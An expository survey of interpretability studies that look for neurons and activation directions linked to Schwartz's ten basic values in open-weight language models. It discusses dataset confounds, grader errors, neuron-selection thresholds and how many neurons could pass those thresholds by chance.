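# Locating neurons and model components tied to Schwartz basic values in language models

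## Schwartz's ten values and the parts of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its text often favours one human value over another. For example, if a user asks whether to take a better-paid job far from an ailing parent, the model's answer may favour the parent or the career. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to find which internal parts of a model cause these leanings. They study open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect, and use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of values.

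Before this technique was applied to values, other researchers had used it to find individual units, called neurons, that seemed to store facts, handle a particular language or carry personality traits, and had edited them to change what a model wrote. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the search to Schwartz's values with a method they call ValueLocate. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compare the values a model expresses without instruction with those it expresses when instructed, and look for both neurons and value vectors, which are directions in the model's internal activity.

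### Ten values in a circle

Schwartz set out his theory in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), with survey evidence from 20 countries. He defines a basic value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance from person to person, and serves as a guiding principle in life. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (1994), he counts security and independence as values, but not thirst or a liking for blue ties. He derived ten basic values from three requirements every human group must meet: its members' biological needs, coordination among them, and the group's survival. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, since people who live together must hold back impulses that would hurt others.

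The definitions below are slightly shortened from *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012). The last column lists the four higher-order values, which are broader groups of the ten.

| Basic value | Central goal | Examples | Higher-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | creativity, freedom | Openness to change |
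| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself | enjoying life | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success, by the standards of one's society | ambition, capability | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth, authority | Self-enhancement |
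| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | social order, national security | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses likely to upset others or break social norms | politeness, obedience | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | devoutness, humility | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | helpfulness, honesty | Self-transcendence |
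| Universalism | Tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | equality, social justice | Self-transcendence |

The rows follow the order of the value circle, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Two values are close together on the circle if a person can pursue both in the same act, and far apart if pursuing one interferes with the other. For example, defying an authority serves self-direction and stimulation but violates conformity. Achievement is opposite benevolence because seeking personal success tends to get in the way of helping people who need it. Power is next to achievement because both concern social superiority. The arrangement reduces to two oppositions, one between openness to change and conservation and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

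Tradition and conformity share one wedge of the circle, with tradition on the outside. Both involve subordinating oneself to society's expectations. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes conformity, which is deference to parents, teachers and bosses, from tradition, which is deference to religious and cultural customs.

Hedonism belongs to two groups because it shares a motive with each of its neighbours. Like achievement, it involves a focus on self-centred satisfaction, and like stimulation, it involves a desire for pleasant arousal. Schwartz and colleagues report that hedonism lies closer to openness to change in about two thirds of survey samples. Schwartz's *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021) is slightly inconsistent, listing hedonism under openness to change in the text but putting it on the border in the table. Su and colleagues,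 who search for neurons by higher-order value, place it under openness to change.

The borders between the other values are not sharp either. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that the values form a continuum of motives and that "our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary". Two decades later, he and his colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, splitting security, for example, into personal and societal security. A model may therefore have no single set of "security neurons". Texts about burglar alarms and texts about a stable government both count as security, but a network may use different parts to process them. A neuron active on both conformity and security text may also be a valid finding, since both values concern the protection of order.

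The circle is a good standard for the broad pattern of values but less good for their exact positions. Schwartz and colleagues drew on maps of survey answers from 344 samples in 83 countries. In about half of the samples that answered Schwartz's portrait questionnaire, universalism and benevolence had swapped places. They add that the distances around the circle may be unequal, so the value directly opposite another need not be the one it conflicts with most. A model that didn't reproduce the textbook order exactly would therefore resemble many human samples.

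### The questionnaire

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, or PVQ, measures the ten values without asking about values at all. Each item describes a person, and the respondent says how similar that person is. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, which he wrote for the European Social Survey, gives this item for achievement:

> "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people."

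The question that goes with it is "How much like you is this person?" The respondent ticks one of six boxes, which researchers turn into a score:

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 6 | very much like me |
| 5 | like me |
| 4 | somewhat like me |
| 3 | a little like me |
| 2 | not like me |
| 1 | not like me at all |

(The numbering varies. The 2021 repository gives the lowest answer a 0, so a bare average PVQ score means little without its scale.)

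The questionnaire has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items, and both Su and colleagues and Han and colleagues give the 40-item version to language models. It doesn't always separate the values even in people. In Schwartz's 2021 figures, all ten values were distinct in 44 percent of 97 samples, and at least eight were distinct in 88 percent, with at most one neighbouring pair mixed together. Many of those samples were small, which makes the values harder to separate, but when a model's answers blur neighbouring values, the blurring may still come from the questionnaire.

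Schwartz also asks researchers to correct for respondents who give every item a high rating. One way is to subtract each respondent's average over all items, which leaves the importance of each value relative to the rest. He wants this relative figure because conduct depends on trade-offs between values. The correction is also useful with language models. If an edit makes a model rate every portrait one point higher, its raw achievement score rises by a point but its corrected score stays the same. The corrected score better describes what happened to the model's priorities.

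### Layers, heads and neurons

The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta that both Su and colleagues and Han and colleagues use, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. A layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector it received. Su and colleagues write the step as

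*h*ˡ = *h*ˡ⁻¹ + *A*ˡ + *F*ˡ

where *h*ˡ is the vector at one token position after layer *l*, *A*ˡ is what the attention block added and *F*ˡ is what the feed-forward block added. This running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token that could come next.

An attention block consists of several attention heads working side by side, 32 per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. For the current token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to each one before it, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. Heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. If a prompt begins with an instruction to prioritise tradition, heads must carry the effect of that instruction forward to the positions where the answer takes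 shape. (Engineers call the vectors that a head averages "values", a coincidence of vocabulary that has nothing to do with Schwartz.)

The feed-forward block works on each position separately, and its units are the neurons. Han and colleagues write its output as a sum with one term per neuron:

output = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*w*ₙ,  with  *a*ᵢ = σ(*u*ᵢ · *x*)

Here *x* is the residual stream after a rescaling step. Neuron *i* has an input direction *u*ᵢ, and the product *u*ᵢ · *x* measures how far the stream points that way. A non-linear function σ turns that product into a single number, the activation *a*ᵢ. The neuron then adds its output direction *w*ᵢ, scaled by *a*ᵢ, to the stream. Training fixes *u*ᵢ and *w*ᵢ, so only the activation changes from text to text. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 such neurons in each layer and nearly 459,000 in total.

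Because the output is a sum, an edit to one neuron is easy to describe. Tripling *a*ᵢ triples the length of the vector the neuron adds without changing its direction. Setting *a*ᵢ to zero removes that neuron's term and leaves the other terms in the block unchanged. But later layers take the altered stream as input, so their activations change too. Finding the full effect of an edit therefore requires running the model, not just inspecting *w*ᵢ.

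Llama and Qwen models (Qwen is Alibaba's family of open-weight models) complicate the definition of an activation. Their feed-forward blocks are gated, which means that every neuron has two input directions, *g*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ:

*a*ᵢ = SiLU(*g*ᵢ · *x*) × (*u*ᵢ · *x*)

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate that lets the second through or holds it back. The sum over neurons keeps its form, but "the activation" could now mean either the output of the gate or the full product. In the sum, it means the product, which multiplies *w*ᵢ. For example, if *g*ᵢ · *x* = 2 and *u*ᵢ · *x* = −3, the gate gives about 1.76, which looks like a neuron that is firing, but the product is about −5.3, so the neuron writes the reverse of its output direction.

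Su et al. and Han et al. define their neurons with the ungated formula, although the Llama and Qwen models they test are gated. This difference can change which neurons a rule selects if the rule counts how often an activation rises above zero, but it hardly matters if the rule uses only output directions.

### Three meanings of "tied to a value"

Calling the neurons found by a search "tied to benevolence" may mean only that they are more active on benevolent text than on other text. A researcher can establish this by recording the neurons' activity as the model runs, without changing the model.

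A stronger claim is that changing the neurons can shift what the model writes, for example that amplifying them makes its replies more benevolent. This is a claim of sufficiency, in the limited sense that the edit is enough to produce the shift.

The claim is that the unmodified model needs these neurons to express benevolence. If so, removing them should make its replies less benevolent.

A neuron can track a value even if the model doesn't need that neuron to express the value. Suppose a neuron's activation is positive in 80 of 100 benevolent replies and in 10 of 100 others. The model answers a set of questions from people with a sick friend, and a second language model scores the replies for benevolence, giving them an average of 4.2 out of 5. The researcher then sets the neuron to zero and asks the same questions again, and the average is still 4.2.

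This could happen in at least two ways. Perhaps fifty other neurons write almost the same direction, so removing one makes no visible difference. Or perhaps the neuron responds to words like "friend" and "care" once they are already in the text, and its output affects only the grammar of the next few words. Amplifying the neuron tenfold would help to distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the replies may well grow warmer, and the neuron would then pass the test for sufficiency despite failing the test for necessity. Removing the whole group of neurons together would be a better test of necessity.

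Both kinds of edit can mislead. A tenfold activation may never occur on ordinary text, and if it doesn't, the warmer replies show that the model can be pushed toward benevolence but little about how it produces benevolent replies without the edit. Removing neurons the model needs for writing coherent sentences lowers every score, including benevolence, so a drop in benevolence is informative only when compared with the drop from removing an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

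Su and colleagues consider simply deactivating neurons meaningless for values. To strengthen a value, they amplify the neurons they have linked to it and, in the same edit, suppress those linked to its opposite. A higher score afterward is evidence that the two changes together are sufficient to strengthen the value in the model. Testing whether the model relied on any of those neurons before the edit requires a separate experiment.

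## The texts used to separate one value from another

Researchers choose which neurons to edit by comparing a model's activations on two sets of text, one that expresses a value and one that doesn't. Any other difference between the sets can distort the result. If the security texts all mention passwords and the other texts never do, a neuron that responds to passwords will look like a security neuron.

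Statisticians call such an unwanted difference a confound. The most likely confounds here are topic, vocabulary, tone and role-play. It also matters whether the second set opposes the value or merely lacks it, because comparing kind people with cruel people may pick out different neurons than comparing kind people with people the text reveals nothing about.

### Portraits of a person and the opposite person

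Su and colleagues used GPT-4o to build a dataset called ValueInsight, which contains 640 short second-person portraits and 15,000 questions. For each of the four higher-order values, GPT-4o wrote 80 portraits of someone who holds the value and 80 of someone with the opposite outlook. It worked from a list of "atomic values", such as creativity and freedom for openness to change. Each portrait had to be at least 50 words long and avoid the words on the list.

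There are about 300 questions for each atomic value. Each describes an everyday dilemma on a topic such as family or the environment and asks what the respondent thinks or would do. GPT-4o revised the questions to remove judgmental phrasing and words like "honest" that hint at a preferred answer.

The model under study receives a portrait, a question and an instruction to "forget who you are and fully immerse yourself in the value described", including the tone and attitude. Both halves of the contrast contain this instruction, so role-play alone can't explain a difference between them. But the search may still find neurons that matter when the model plays a character but not when it answers as itself.

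Topic is also fairly well controlled, since both kinds of portrait come with questions about the same value. Vocabulary is harder to control, because a ban on "freedom" doesn't keep out "unconventional" or "explore". Su and colleagues define a neuron's activation over the input, which consists of the portrait and the question, so much of the contrast for a value depends on the wording of 160 portraits.

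Tone probably differs too, by an amount that depends on the value. The opposite of a forgiving, honest and loyal person is unpleasant, but the opposite of an ambitious and wealthy one may be likeable. A neuron that responds to unpleasant people could therefore be mistaken for one tied to the opposite of self-transcendence.

Using antonyms causes a further difficulty, because the opposite of an obedient, moderate and traditional person sounds much like a portrait of openness to change. If a search then finds that conservation and openness neurons work against each other, that opposition may come from the portraits. The lists also put "pleasure" and "enjoying life" under both openness to change and self-enhancement, so one pleasure neuron could qualify for both.

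### Pairs that share a scene

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, show that vocabulary can badly distort a contrast. Their method, ConVA, looks for value vectors rather than neurons and covers all ten basic values. They first asked GPT-4o for 100 sentences that promote a value and 100 that resist it. For security, they listed the 25 most frequent words in each half, leaving out common words like "the". Only three words appeared on both lists. "Online", "digital" and "financial" were frequent only in the half promoting security, so a classifier could have separated the halves by detecting mentions of computers and money.

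They therefore had GPT-4o write matched pairs. Four prompts, which combine first or third person with statement or question, each produce 25 texts that express the value. For each text, GPT-4o then writes a counterpart in which the person does the opposite, while the scene and sentence structure change as little as possible. An invented pair for security might be:

> **Expresses security:** When the firm offered Maria a post abroad, she kept her old job because her family could rely on the salary.
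>
> **Opposes security:** When the firm offered Maria a post abroad, she left her old job because she liked not knowing what the next year would bring.

The opposing text must also justify what the person does. Without that rule, GPT-4o might write these texts as cautionary tales, and the classifier could learn to detect disapproval.

The pairing worked well by the researchers' own measure. In the new security texts, 17 of the 25 most frequent words appeared in both halves, including "family" and "financial". Words found only in the security half now included "safe", "secure" and "peace", while those only in the other half included "freely" and "unpredictability".

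Security is still confounded with stimulation in these pairs. Maria rejects security by leaving, but her departure is also a good example of stimulation. A direction learned from such pairs could therefore represent more security, less stimulation, or both.

Jin and colleagues also checked their vectors by finding the tokens each promotes most strongly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the achievement vector promotes "perseverance" and the hedonism vector promotes "indulge", which both fit their values. The security vector promotes "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing" and "/security", which seem more related to software than to personal safety. The universalism vector promotes "kindness" and "compassionate", which fit benevolence at least as well.

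A hundred pairs is also a small sample. ConVA finds its direction with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream. For a model with 4,096 such numbers, a probe can separate almost any 200 texts perfectly, even if the labels are random, because there are far more weights than texts. Jin and colleagues therefore judge the probe by its accuracy on separate test texts, which guards against chance patterns but not against a confound that the test texts share.

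The number of pairs matters more for some values than for others. With only 80 percent of the pairs, steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward hedonism and stimulation worked as well as with the full set, but the success rate for achievement and power fell by about 13 to 40 percent.

### Answers to real questions

The scenes GPT-4o invented may differ from what people actually ask. Han and colleagues instead selected 26,334 opening messages relevant to Schwartz's values from ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two collections of real conversations with language models. The model under study answered them with and without an instruction to prioritise a value, which was placed before the user's message as a system prompt.

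Each value has 500 system prompts, made by combining five templates with 100 definitions of the value, and one is picked at random for each message to avoid dependence on one wording. One template sets up a role-play of someone who rates the value 6 out of 6. Another shows a survey question about the value with "strongly agree" already chosen.

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then graded every answer on a five-step scale from strongly opposing the value to strongly supporting it. It was instructed to judge intentions and actions rather than phrases like "I value". Han and colleagues used these grades to divide the answers into a set that expresses the value and a set that doesn't. They did this separately for prompted and unprompted answers, so the two kinds are never contrasted with each other.

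The main confound is topic. In one example, a user asks how to increase their salary, and the model suggests learning new skills, negotiating and seeking promotion. The answer counts as expressing achievement, but almost any helpful answer to that question would. The other set need not contain an answer to the same question, or to any question about work.

Averaging over many prompts reduces noise from individual prompts, as Han and colleagues argue, but it can't remove a topic that is consistently more common in one set. Suppose 30 percent of the achievement answers concern careers, against 5 percent of the others. The difference between the two averages will then contain 25 percent of whatever distinguishes career talk from other talk, however many answers the researchers average.

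The prompted condition has an additional confound because the model is instructed to express the value in every answer. An answer is therefore labelled "not expressed" either because the question left no room for the value or because the model didn't follow the instruction. Some of the contrast may reflect instruction-following, and Han and colleagues do find a component of this kind.

### Neutral answers instead of opposed ones

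Each of the roughly 26,000 examples in *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) consists of a question, the name of a value, an answer that expresses the value and an answer that is neutral about it rather than opposed to it. Of these, 911 come from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaire items, and about 25,500 from Touché, a collection of arguments labelled with the values behind them. The examples cover 20 values: the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory, plus objectivity as a further part of universalism.

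If Maria asked whether to take the job abroad, an answer expressing security might advise her to stay because her family needs the salary. A neutral answer might suggest that she ask when the firm needs a decision. Comparing these two answers avoids confusing more security with less stimulation. But only the first answer takes a side, so a neuron that responds to definite advice could look like a security neuron, and like a neuron for each of the other 19 values.

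Abootorabi and colleagues compare directions rather than neurons, and they have a partial remedy. Before comparing the 20 directions, they subtract the average of all of them from each one:

*ṽ*ᵦ = *v*ᵦ − (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*₂₀) / 20

where *v*ᵦ is the direction for value *b*. If taking a side adds the same vector to every direction, the subtraction removes it completely. Schwartz's correction for people who give every questionnaire item a high rating works in the same way. It has the same cost, since it also removes anything the values really have in common. A neuron search that contrasts one value with neutral text and omits this step keeps the confound.

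They also recalculated their vectors with 200 new examples per value, with paraphrased questions and answers, and with only the examples labeled with a single value. Paraphrasing tests whether the vectors depend on exact wording, but it leaves other features of the text in place, such as how firm the advice is. The single-label test is useful because an argument for banning a dangerous product may concern both security and universalism, and a direction learned from it would mix the two.

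The designs leave different confounds in place:

| | ValueInsight portraits | ConVA pairs | Graded answers | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half | opposite person | opposite action | value not expressed | value absent |
| Topic | similar questions | same scene | can differ widely | same question |
| Vocabulary | listed value words excluded | some value words remain | not matched | value words more likely in one half |
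| Tone | can differ | partly matched | can differ | firm against noncommittal |
| Role-play | in both halves | none | in both halves when prompted | none |

### How well language models tell the values apart

The first two designs rely on GPT-4o to write text for the right value, and Han and colleagues rely on GPT-4o-mini to recognise the value. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested how well models recognise the ten basic values. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 per value. Two language models had agreed on each text's label, and two people also labelled each text independently. In 21 runs with different models, they asked the model to rank the three values that best fit each text. One model often gave unusable output, so the overall figures cover the other 20 runs.

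The models ranked the right value first 68.3 percent of the time and in their top three 89.2 percent of the time. When their first choice was wrong, it was a neighbour of the right value on the value circle 50.9 percent of the time. The researchers calculated that this figure would be 24.4 percent if errors were random apart from each model's general preference for certain labels. When a model wrongly chose a neighbour, it still ranked the right value second or third 87.5 percent of the time.

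Many of these errors run mostly in one direction:

| Value in the text | Value the models named | Share of texts | Share in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

One-way errors are worse for a neuron search than random ones because they fill one half with texts of a particular neighbouring value. Random errors mainly weaken the contrast, since they scatter texts of every value across both halves.

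Suppose a researcher used a typical model from this study to sort the 1,000 texts into "benevolence" and "other". The models recognised 81.8 percent of the benevolence texts, so the benevolence set would contain about 82 of them, along with about 30 universalism texts. If there were no other errors, a neuron that fires on every universalism text and on nothing else would fire on about 27 percent of the benevolence set and 8 percent of the rest. Su and colleagues select neurons whose firing rates differ by at least 3 percentage points, so their rule would count this one as a benevolence neuron.

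The models recognised only 47.5 percent of the universalism texts. Chetvergov and colleagues examined 23 texts that at least half of the models had mistaken for benevolence, and found that the models typically treated concern for everyone as care for particular people. The texts that remain under universalism are therefore probably less about compassion, so a search for universalism neurons could miss those that respond to concern for strangers.

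Searching by higher-order value avoids some of this confusion, since each of the four confusions in the table is between values in the same group, if hedonism is counted under openness to change. But 55.5 percent of all errors were between groups. For example, the models labeled security texts "power" about four times as often as expected by chance, apparently because they confused protective control with domination.

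These error rates may not apply to the neuron studies. The models had to choose one value from a list of names without definitions, while GPT-4o-mini received a definition and judged one value at a time. Some texts were also ambiguous, and the two human annotators chose the same value for only 62.4 percent of the texts. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the errors, because the models' accuracy rose only to 70.6 percent on the 611 texts where both annotators agreed with the reference label.

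Judging one value at a time does not prevent the confusion either. A grader can reasonably say that kindness to a stranger is benevolent and, when asked separately, that it is universalist. The check that Jin and colleagues made on their pairs has the same limit. Three people judged 95 to 99 percent of a sample suitable, but they were asked whether each text fitted its intended value or its opposite, not whether a neighbouring value fitted better.

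If a search finds the same neurons for benevolence and universalism, the grader may have mixed up the texts, or the model under study may process the two values in the same place. Grading the texts again with a different model would help show which, because models differ greatly in their errors. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, for instance, mistook 80 percent of the universalism texts for benevolence, and Chetvergov and colleagues found that models from the same family were hardly more alike in their errors than models from different families. If the neurons still overlapped after the regrading, the overlap would more likely be due to the model under study.

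A more direct test would contrast a value with a neighbouring value, which none of the four designs is intended to do. In one text Maria might give her savings to her sister, and in the other to refugees she will never meet. Both texts describe generosity and could share most of their wording, so a neuron that responded only to the first would be a much better candidate for benevolence than one that merely distinguished generosity from selfishness.

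## Choosing neurons by how often they fire

Once the two sets of text exist, ValueLocate chooses neurons by counting how often each one fires, meaning how often its activation is above zero. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) had already used such counts in *Language-Specific Neurons* to look for neurons that fire often on text in one or two languages and rarely on the rest. Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) used a rule close to ValueLocate's in *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, comparing how often neurons fire when a model plays an extrovert and when it plays an introvert.

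### The rule step by step

Su and colleagues apply the same steps to each higher-order value. For conservation, they are:

1. Give the model a prompt containing a portrait of someone who holds conservation values and a question. Record the neuron's activation at each of the *T* tokens and add the activations up: *m* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*_T.
2. Mark the prompt 1 if *m* is above zero and 0 if it isn't.
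3. Average the marks over all *N* prompts of this kind. The result, *p*⁺, is the neuron's firing probability.
4. Repeat the first three steps with portraits of the opposite person to get *p*⁻.
5. Subtract: *δ* = *p*⁺ − *p*⁻. If *δ* is above 3 percentage points, the neuron counts as a conservation neuron. If it is below −3 points, the neuron counts as tied to the opposite of conservation.

Step 2 separates neurons only because activations can be negative. The output of SiLU, the gate function in Llama models, never falls below about −0.28 but has no upper limit, so a few large positive activations can outweigh many small negative ones. For example, activations of 1.0 on 30 tokens and −0.2 on 120 tokens add up to 6, so the neuron fires on that prompt even though its activation is positive on only a fifth of the tokens.

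Su and colleagues' formula leaves out the gate, so it is unclear whether they add up the gate's outputs or the full products. Deng and colleagues include the gate in their formula and count its output.

Here are three invented neurons, each tested on 1,000 prompts a side:

| Neuron | Average total, conservation | Average total, opposite | Fires, conservation | Fires, opposite | *δ* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
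| A | 0.3 | −0.2 | 540 | 470 | +7 points | conservation neuron |
| B | −1.1 | −0.6 | 310 | 390 | −8 points | neuron for the opposite |
| C | 60 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | missed |

Neuron C is ten times as active when the portrait expresses conservation, and a ranking by average activation would put it first. The rule doesn't select it because its total is positive on every prompt. It does select neuron A, whose average total barely changes, because that total is close to zero. If the output directions of A and C are about equally long, switching the portrait changes C's contribution to the residual stream far more than A's.

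The rule is better suited to neurons whose activations switch between positive and negative. Deng and colleagues show one in Llama-3-8B, neuron 12,975 in layer 15. Its activations are mostly above zero when the model plays an agreeable person and mostly just below zero when it plays a disagreeable one. This is the only neuron whose activations they plot, so it is hard to know how typical it is.

Summing a neuron's activation over a whole prompt makes the rule even less sensitive. Su and colleagues asked GPT-4o for questions of at least 100 words, and the instruction to the model adds more text that is the same in both conditions. If a neuron responds only to the words of the portrait, its activation on those words must outweigh its total over the rest of the prompt to change the sign. Deng and colleagues instead count each token of the model's answer separately. A neuron that is positive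 on 70 percent of the tokens in one condition and 55 percent in the other then differs by 15 points, even if its total is positive for every answer. But their count also picks up neurons that merely respond to words the model has just written.

Su and colleagues call this step "differential causal mediation analysis", but it only records activations, so it can't show that a neuron affects the answer.

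### The neurons it selected

In Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than 0.4 percent of the 14,336 neurons in each layer passed, or at most 57 per layer. Most of them were near layer 15, about halfway through the model, and their distribution across layers had much the same shape for all four higher-order values. Su and colleagues also tested Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Google's gemma-2-9B, and again found that few neurons passed in any layer and that the four distributions were similar.

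The small share is a poor measure of how much of the network handles values, because it depends heavily on the rule for choosing neurons. Deng and colleagues required a difference of 10 points rather than 3, yet found around 20,000 personality neurons in Llama-3-8B, about 4 percent of the total. That model has as many neurons as Llama-3.1-8B. Much of the gap probably comes from counting tokens instead of whole prompts, though personality may also involve more neurons than values do.

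The similar distributions are also hard to interpret. The model may process all four values in the same layers. But ValueLocate compares each value only with its own opposite, so it could select the same neuron for several values because that neuron fires more on portraits of pleasant people.

*Following the Whispers of Values* (2025) describes a rule that would exclude such a neuron. It takes the share of tokens on which a neuron fires for each of 12 values, rescales the 12 shares so that they add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

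*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₂ log *p*₁₂)

Entropy is zero if the neuron fires for only one value and is highest, at about 2.5, if it fires equally often for all 12. The rule keeps neurons with low entropy. It adapts a method that Tang and colleagues used for languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) describes that method as highly dependent on its thresholds. One of these thresholds keeps the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). A search with that threshold will always select some neurons, even if the texts have nothing to do with the labels, whereas ValueLocate's fixed threshold can select none.

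ValueLocate doesn't search for the ten basic values separately, so a conservation neuron may respond to security, conformity, tradition or all three. Averaging over the group can also miss a neuron tied to only one of them. Of the 15 atomic values that Su and colleagues list under conservation, seven belong to security and four to tradition. Suppose a neuron fires 10 points more often on the conservation side when the question concerns security, and shows no difference on other questions. If every atomic value has the same number of questions, its overall difference is 4.7 points, so it passes. A neuron that shows the same 10-point difference only on tradition questions would average 2.7 points and fail.

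### Why the threshold is 3 points

Su and colleagues chose the threshold by trying several on Llama-3.1-8B and editing the neurons that each one selected, always with the same strength setting. One language model then scored how strongly the edited model's answers expressed the value, and GPT-4o graded their fluency and grammar from 1 to 5.

A lower threshold selects more neurons and so makes the edit larger, which raises the value scores but makes the writing worse. Su and colleagues chose 3 points because text quality levels off there while the value scores are still fairly high. Deng and colleagues chose 10 points in the same way, by weighing personality scores against fluency.

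This is a sensible way to choose how many neurons to edit, but it doesn't test whether each neuron is really tied to the value. If each edit were stronger, editing fewer neurons might well damage the text, so the threshold would have to be higher even though the evidence about each neuron would be the same. The 3-point threshold therefore has no particular statistical meaning, and some neurons may pass it by luck.

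### How many neurons would pass by luck

Su and colleagues don't estimate this number. The following arithmetic is not theirs, and it gives only a rough idea.

ValueInsight has an average of 3,750 questions for each higher-order value. Suppose the model receives each question once with a portrait on each side, that all these prompts are independent, and that a neuron fires on half of them whatever the portrait. The observed difference will still rarely be exactly zero. Its standard error, which measures the typical size of such random differences, is

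√(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,750 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 3,750) ≈ 0.0115,

or about 1.2 percentage points. A difference of 3 points is 2.6 standard errors, and luck alone produces one at least that large, in either direction, about 0.9 percent of the time. If all 14,336 neurons in a layer fired half the time, about 135 would pass by luck, more than twice as many as ValueLocate actually found.

The true figure must therefore be lower for most neurons. One reason is that neurons that rarely fire have less room to vary, and so do those that almost always fire:

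| Prompts on which the neuron fires | Standard error of the difference | Share passing by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 points | 0.9% |
| 20% or 80% | 0.92 points | 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.69 points | 0.0015% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.50 points | practically none |

Many neurons probably belong in the lower rows. If a neuron's activation is slightly negative on average, its total over a few hundred tokens will be negative on nearly every prompt, even if it is positive on many of the tokens.

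Pairing the questions also lowers the standard error. If the same question appears on both sides, a neuron that fires because the question mentions a hospital will fire on both sides, and the effect cancels out. Only questions where the portrait changes whether the neuron fires add to the random error. If that happens on 10 percent of the questions, the standard error falls to about 0.5 points, and a 3-point difference is then almost impossible by chance.

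But reusing the portraits makes a neuron more likely to pass by chance. There are only 80 portraits on each side, so if the 3,750 questions are spread evenly over them, each portrait appears about 47 times. In the extreme case that a neuron's firing depends only on the portrait, the 3,750 prompts give no more information than 80 independent ones. The standard error is then 7.9 points, and about 70 percent of the neurons that fire half the time would pass. These neurons do respond to something in those portraits, but not necessarily to the value, and a new set of portraits could give a different list of neurons.

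We can't tell from the published counts which of these effects is larger. If 30 percent of the neurons in a layer fired half the time and the rest almost always or almost never, the first calculation would predict that about 40 neurons per layer pass by chance, compared with the 57 or fewer that did pass. The concentration near layer 15 is some evidence against chance, since neurons that passed by chance should be spread more evenly, unless the middle layers have more neurons whose totals are close to zero. The editing experiments, in which the selected neurons shifted value scores and random ones did not, also suggest that the lists aren't entirely due to chance, although a list could produce that result even if a third of its neurons had been selected by chance.

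Shuffling the labels would show how many neurons pass by chance. The researcher would randomly label 80 of a value's 160 portraits "conservation" and the other 80 "opposite", then recalculate every neuron's difference. Any neuron that passed would have done so by chance, and repeating the shuffle a thousand times would give the average number of such neurons in each layer. A list of 57 neurons would be mostly sound if that average were 5, but nearly worthless if it were 50. Shuffling whole portraits rather than single prompts makes the estimate account for the reuse of portraits across prompts.

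The test would also take little compute, because it doesn't require running the model again. ValueLocate reduces each prompt to a single 0 or 1 per neuron, so the data for 7,500 prompts and nearly 459,000 neurons take up about 430 megabytes. However, the test would not detect confounds. A neuron that responds to unpleasant people would pass with the real labels and usually fail with shuffled ones, just as a true conservation neuron would.

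By the same arithmetic, the 3-point threshold can't simply be reused for narrower values. An atomic value such as creativity has about 300 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points under the original assumptions. Among neurons that fire 50% of the time, nearly half would then pass the threshold by chance.

### Methods that trace the effect on the answer

Su and colleagues compared ValueLocate with three attribution methods, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to a model's output. None of them was designed for values.

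- **LPIP**, from Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, scores a neuron by how much its output raises the log probability of the predicted token. It then uses inner products to find earlier neurons that help activate the high-scoring ones. (They call the high-scoring ones "value neurons", which has nothing to do with human values.)
- **QRNCA**, from Chen, Dejl and Toni (2024), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, turns a question into multiple choice and estimates how much the probability of the right answer changes as a neuron's activation rises from zero to its actual level. It gives less weight to neurons that score highly on many different questions, and removes those tied to common words or to option letters such as "A".
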